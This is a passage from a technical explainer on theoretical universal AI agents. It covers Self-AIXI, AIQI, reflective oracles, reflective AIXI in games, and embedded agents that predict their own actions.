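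Catt and colleagues exclude such cases with a second assumption, called being sensible off-policy. Roughly, the agent's shortfall from the optimum after its worst possible action must not be much larger than its shortfall after the actions it actually takes. They conjecture that this holds except for some exotic classes. In the example, the agent's forecasts fall 0.3 short of the optimum in the corridor and 0.5 short in the room, a ratio of about 1.7. The proof allows a ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

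Like Wyeth (2025) in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Kim and Lee (2026) in *A Model-Free Universal AI* call the original proof's assumptions unjustified. They repair the proof by making Self-AIXI choose a random action with some small probability at each step. In the example, a random move would eventually take the agent through the door, and it would discover which button it presses. The proof then no longer needs the second assumption, but the agent's own policy must still be in its class. Because the agent never stops making random moves, its value only comes within some ε of the optimum.

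### Predicting rewards without a model

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, directly predicts its return, the discounted total of its rewards over the next $H$ steps, for each action it could take now, without modeling the environment or its own policy. It usually chooses the action with the highest predicted return and sometimes acts at random. With $H = 50$, the agent learns the return from a given step only 49 steps later, so it rotates through several predictors. Each learns from past returns spaced far enough apart that one is complete before the predictor's next turn.

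AIQI still needs an assumption about itself. Its returns depend on its later actions, so each predictor's hypothesis class must contain the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy, which in turn depends on the predictors. Reflective oracles can satisfy this condition too, if AIQI is allowed to break ties at random. Under this condition, Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value, with suitable settings, eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best possible in every environment in the class. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this for general environments if ε is below 1/4.

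AIQI can do badly when it learns from a history that another policy produced. Suppose the past actions came from a policy that always pressed the bad button in the room with the two buttons. AIQI would learn that entering the room leads to low returns and might stay out, although it could have pressed the good button itself. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it learns only how the buttons work and plans its own presses.

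## Can an AIXI-like agent be placed inside its own hypothesis class?

An agent like AIXI can belong to its own hypothesis class if the hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015.

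An oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question doesn't solve AIXI's problem, because the diagonal proof applies again to any agent that uses the oracle. A reflective oracle avoids this because it can answer some questions at random.

### A program that contradicts the oracle

Each question asks whether a given program $T$, run on a given input $x$, prints 1 with probability greater than a given fraction $p$. The programs can use random coin flips, so this probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

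Suppose $T$ asks the oracle whether $T$ prints 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. (A standard construction lets a program contain a copy of its own code.) If the oracle always answers yes, $T$ always prints 0, so the answer should have been no. If it always answers no, $T$ always prints 1, so the answer should have been yes. Answering yes 60% of the time fails too, because $T$ then prints 1 with probability only 40%, and the oracle should always have answered no.

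The only consistent oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. $T$ then prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which equals the threshold, where the definition allows any answer.

In general, an oracle $O$ is reflective if every program $T$ and input $x$ have a cutoff $q$ such that

$$P[T^O(x)=1] \;\leq\; q \;\leq\; 1 - P[T^O(x)=0],$$

and the oracle always answers yes if $p < q$ and always answers no if $p > q$. Here $T^O$ means $T$ running with access to $O$. At $p = q$ the oracle may randomise.

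If $T$ always prints 0 or 1, then $q$ is the probability that it prints 1. But suppose $T$ prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. Then $q$ can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, which turns a semimeasure into a proper probability distribution.

A program can find $q$ by repeated halving. It queries 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and ten queries determine $q$ to within about a thousandth. It never has to run $T$, so two programs can predict each other without an endless regress.

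### Why such an oracle exists

A more complex program might try to detect the oracle's randomness by repeating its query. Suppose $T$ queries the oracle three times on whether $T$ prints 1 with a probability above 0.4, then prints 0 if most of the answers are yes and 1 otherwise. If each answer is yes with probability $z$, the majority is yes with probability $3z^2 - 2z^3$, so $T$ prints 1 with probability $1 - 3z^2 + 2z^3$. This falls continuously from 1 to 0 as $z$ rises from 0 to 1, so it must equal 0.4 at some point, which is $z \approx 0.567$. An oracle that answers yes with this probability is consistent.

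A full oracle has to answer infinitely many questions that depend on each other, which requires a more general argument. Wyeth and colleagues give a detailed version of it. Imagine an infinite table that lists the oracle's probability of answering yes to every question, along with output probabilities for every program at every stage of its computation. For each table, we define a set of acceptable replacements:

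- If a program's listed probability of printing 1 is above the threshold in a question, the new answer must be yes, and if it is below the threshold, the new answer must be no. If the two are equal, any probability of yes is acceptable.
- If a program is about to toss a coin, its new output probabilities must be the average of those listed for its two possible next states. The same applies if it is about to consult the oracle, with the two states weighted by the listed probabilities of yes and no.

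A reflective oracle corresponds to a table that is an acceptable replacement for itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in Ky Fan's extension to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires that the average of any two acceptable replacements is also acceptable, which is why the oracle must be able to randomise. If it had to give definite answers, yes and no would both be acceptable in the case of equality, but their average would not.

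### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point argument doesn't give a method for finding the oracle. Leike and colleagues describe a program whose successive approximations converge to a reflective oracle, which proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable.

Their program lists all possible questions. At stage $k$, it considers tables of answers to the first $k$ questions, with all probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. For $k = 3$, each of the three answers can take nine values, so there are 729 tables. To check a table, the program runs the machines named in the questions for $k$ steps, using the table to answer their calls to the oracle. It rejects the table if these runs show that an answer is wrong. If the table passes, the program looks for a more precise table that extends it to the next question. If there is none, it goes back and tries another table.

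The search never runs out of tables, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every check. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program's choice at that stage eventually stops changing, though, as usual with limit computability, nothing signals when this has happened.

A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs print, but it can't solve the halting problem. Suppose some program could always use it to do so. We could then compute the probabilities of any limit-computable oracle, and write a deterministic program that computes how the oracle answers a question about that program and does the opposite. The program's output would be certain, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong. Programs can therefore ask the oracle questions, but they can't in general compute how likely each answer is.

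### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares used these oracles in 2015 to define reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. The hypotheses are all programs that can consult one fixed reflective oracle $O$, with $O$ filling in any missing probability. As before, we give each hypothesis a positive weight, and the mixture ξ is their weighted sum.

Leike and colleagues prove that this mixture belongs to its own class and dominates all the other hypotheses in it. Forecasting with ξ requires dividing by the probability of the history so far, which is hard to approximate for the ordinary mixture. Here, the program for ξ can find that probability by querying the oracle about the same program on the shorter history.

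The agent's choices must also be computable with the oracle, even when two actions tie. Reflective AIXI uses a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + V(\alpha) - V(\beta)\big),$$

where $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ are the values of the two actions, and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, the oracle answers yes, and the agent chooses α. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares them in pairs.

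Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor stated this result without proof, and Leike and colleagues later proved it. The result means that reflective AIXI is itself a program with access to $O$. A world containing a machine that runs reflective AIXI is therefore also such a program, and reflective AIXI gives that world a positive weight.

The environment that rewards disobedience no longer leads to a contradiction. This example and the next are derivations, not published results. The environment now runs a copy of the agent's policy that can consult the oracle, and it starts giving reward once the agent and the copy differ. Suppose the agent knows this and looks one step ahead. If its policy were certain to choose α, β would be better, so the policy would not be optimal. It can be optimal only if the copy chooses each action with probability 1/2. The agent and the copy randomise separately, so they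 have a 50% chance of differing at each step. After ten steps, the chance that they have always agreed is about one in a thousand.

The casino that always produces the less likely outcome also enters the hypothesis class. It asks the oracle whether ξ gives the outcome 1 a probability above 1/2, and produces the opposite of the answer. In each round where ξ's forecast is not exactly 1/2, the outcome is certain and the squared errors for the two outcomes add up to at least 1/2. If the casino has a weight of $2^{-10}$, Solomonoff's bound again limits the expected total of these errors over all rounds to about 6.9, so the expected number of such rounds is less than 14. When the forecast is exactly 1/2, the oracle answers at random, and the casino's real probabilities approach those of a fair coin.

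### Matching pennies with a shared oracle

Two players of matching pennies can use the oracle to reason about each other. In the simplest case, both know the game and each other's programs. Player 1, who wins if the coins match, asks the oracle whether player 2 shows heads with probability above 1/2, then shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Player 2 asks the same about player 1, but shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no.

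If player 2 were more likely to show heads, player 1 would always show heads, and player 2 would then always show tails, which is a contradiction. A bias toward tails leads to a similar contradiction. Player 2 must therefore show each side half the time, and by similar reasoning so must player 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues prove more generally that every computable game, with any number of players, has limit-computable strategies, each of which is optimal given the others.

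The grain-of-truth problem concerns players who have to learn each other's strategies. Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies computable with $O$. They construct a strategy ζ in this class that dominates the rest, and each player uses ζ to predict every opponent. The best response to these beliefs is also computable with $O$, so it is in the class, and every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

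If the players know that they are in a repeated game, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees that their play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the players care almost only about the current round, they end up showing heads and tails about equally often. Leike and colleagues had already claimed such a result for players who know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues say that the earlier paper didn't prove the claim or construct the strategy class, and that the players don't need to know what kind of agents they face.

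A Bayesian always has a deterministic best response, but that response may not be computable with the oracle. The Bayesian players end up randomising because they use a strategy that is computable with it, which lets the oracle break exact ties. These ties can occur because ζ includes programs that print nothing. The oracle fills in their predictions, which gives it enough freedom to make the two actions exactly equal in value.

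Nachbar's impossibility theorem doesn't rule out this solution, because it applies only if every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart. Wyeth and colleagues give a strategy that has none. At step $t$, it queries the oracle for what program number $t$ would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has some program number, and at the step with that number, the strategy takes an action that the deterministic strategy never takes.

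### Players who don't know the game

Reflective AIXI doesn't know which game it is playing, or even that it is playing a game. Its beliefs still contain a grain of truth, but this no longer guarantees that it plays well.

In Leike and colleagues' matching pennies example, player 1 repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds, and player 2 wins the rest. Player 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 could win every round by showing the opposite of player 1's pattern. However, if each has a suitable dogmatic prior, both may stick to their routines forever.

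An agent can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling. It chooses one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts for a period as if that hypothesis were true. If an environment has a weight of 1%, the agent follows the best policy for that environment in about 1% of periods. Each period must be long enough to cover most of the rewards that matter.

Thompson samplers explore enough to learn, even in an unknown game with opponents they didn't know existed. For any ε above zero, the probability that each plays within ε of its best response approaches 1 over time. Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior weights to sum to exactly 1 and be computable with the oracle. AIXI's usual weights sum to less than 1, so drawing a hypothesis from them would sometimes fail.

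| Players | What they know at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal players | The game and each other's strategies | Exact Nash equilibrium |
| Bayesian players | A repeated game with visible actions, but not the strategies | Play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Bayesian players | Neither the game nor the strategies | May never approach an equilibrium |
| Thompson samplers | Neither the game nor the strategies | Each one's chance of playing an ε-best response approaches 1 |

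The optimal players in the first row would also respond well to moves that nobody makes. Thompson samplers usually wouldn't, because they can't learn about parts of the game they never reach.

### Agents that predict themselves

The theorem about Self-AIXI's performance assumes that the agent's own policy is in its mixture over policies. Wyeth and colleagues show that this assumption can be satisfied if the policies and environments are all programs that share one reflective oracle. Self-AIXI can then use the oracle to compare the values of its actions, as reflective AIXI does, so at least one version of its policy is in the mixture.

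The theorem's second assumption is that the agent is sensible off-policy. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody has proved it for any classes of policies and environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that the condition fails for Solomonoff-style mixtures. The paper's agents don't need it if they plan increasingly far ahead as time passes, with errors that shrink to zero.

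These agents predict their actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI does. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that produces the whole history, including the agent's actions. With a reflective oracle, the agent and its computable environment together form one of the universes in the class. The agent's predictions of both actions and percepts therefore converge, which was not guaranteed for joint AIXI. Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* also combines a reflective version of Solomonoff induction with an evidential decision theory.

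Like joint AIXI, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents, so it can cooperate with a twin in a single game. Its prior also favours universes that contain similar agents. For example, if an agent's program takes a million bits, the description of a universe with two copies includes the program only once. Describing a universe with two unrelated programs of that size takes about a million more bits, so that universe's weight is smaller by a factor of about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

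In games, these agents approach a state in which each one responds almost optimally to its beliefs, and those beliefs are almost right about what actually happens. This differs from a Nash equilibrium because an agent may believe that if it had acted differently, its opponent would have too.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also introduces an alternative to the reflective oracle, the reflective universal inductor. It is a universal mixture ρ over programs that can query ρ's own forecasts. They do this through an oracle that answers only whether ρ gives the next bit $b$ a probability above $p$ after the string $x$. A reflective oracle adds predictions to the mixture for programs that never print anything. The new oracle leaves such programs out, which makes ρ more like Solomonoff's $M$.

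This has two drawbacks. Agents with a reflective oracle can have different priors, but agents that use this oracle must all share the same one. They can also consult it only a limited number of times before each action, so they can plan a fixed number of steps ahead but not over an infinite future.

### Learning a pattern that covers only part of a sequence

A predictor in its own hypothesis class also does better at a pure prediction task. Solomonoff's $M$ can fail to learn that every even bit copies the one before it, and its class lacks the hypothesis that copies the previous bit at even positions and uses $M$'s own forecasts at odd ones.

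Kusum shows that the corresponding hypothesis is in the reflective class, because a program with the oracle can look up the reflective predictor's forecasts. Dominance therefore limits the predictor's errors on the even bits, whatever the odd bits are.

Unlike the theorem about the rescaled $M$, Kusum's result limits the total error and covers rules that involve chance. A rule may even specify only a range, such as a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 for every third bit, and say nothing about the others. If $d_t$ is the distance between the forecast at step $t$ and the permitted range, then

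$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big] \;\leq\; (K + C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length of the rule's description and $C$ is a constant. If $K + C$ is 20 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.2 is less than 174.

This result also helps an agent that predicts its own actions. In the environment where the reward always equals the action, an agent with the reflective predictor would learn the rule even if an adversary chose its actions, because the actions can be treated as the unpredictable part of the sequence. As before, the guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes, so it doesn't show that the agent will choose well.

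Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, even one that no hypothesis in the class describes. Suppose it keeps forecasting a 65% to 75% chance that the next bit is 1. In the long run, the share of those bits that are 1 will also be in that range, if forecasts near the edges count for less and the total weight of the forecasts grows without limit.

### Choosing and sharing an oracle

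Different reflective oracles give different hypothesis classes. If a program never prints anything, an oracle may assign it any predictions, including the probabilities for a coin whose bias no program can compute. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. Every oracle's class contains all computable distributions, but it isn't known whether any other distribution is in every class.

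The players in a game must also share one oracle. Suppose two players win if they show the same side of a coin, and each shows heads if the oracle answers that the other is more likely to show heads. One reflective oracle can answer yes to both, so both show heads. Another can answer no to both, so both show tails. Each oracle is consistent, but if player 1 uses the first and player 2 uses the second, they show different sides even though each is certain that they will match. (This example is derived from the definition.)

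Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that real players share an oracle. They think the assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest it might fit members of a common culture.

Reflective oracles are not computable, so no ordinary computer can run reflective AIXI exactly. Even with a limit-computable oracle, the solution applies only to agents with unlimited time. It doesn't let an agent with a fixed time per step include itself among hypotheses that must run within that time.

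### A machine the agent can't identify as itself

Reflective AIXI can consider a world containing a machine that runs reflective AIXI, but it still treats its own actions as inputs from outside that world. Suppose a room contains two identical computers running reflective AIXI, each connected to a lamp and receiving the same percepts. In one hypothesis, the agent's actions control the left lamp and the right computer is another agent. In a second, the roles are reversed. As long as the two computers act alike, both hypotheses fit everything the agent sees.

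If the computers break a tie differently, the agent can find out which lamp follows its actions. But the corresponding hypothesis still takes those actions as inputs. It may correctly predict that a hammer blow would stop the computer, yet accept actions from the agent afterwards. Adding the machine to the hypothesis class therefore doesn't teach the agent that damage to the machine would affect its choices.

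An agent that predicts its own actions can represent this connection, because its hypotheses generate the actions too. Under one hypothesis, the agent's computer produces the actions, and a blow to the computer changes or ends them. Under another, the actions continue as before. Both hypotheses may give the same predictions until the blow falls, and the convergence theorems apply only to what the agent experiences. Before the blow, whether the agent expects to be harmed depends on its prior and on what it has learned from less serious damage.
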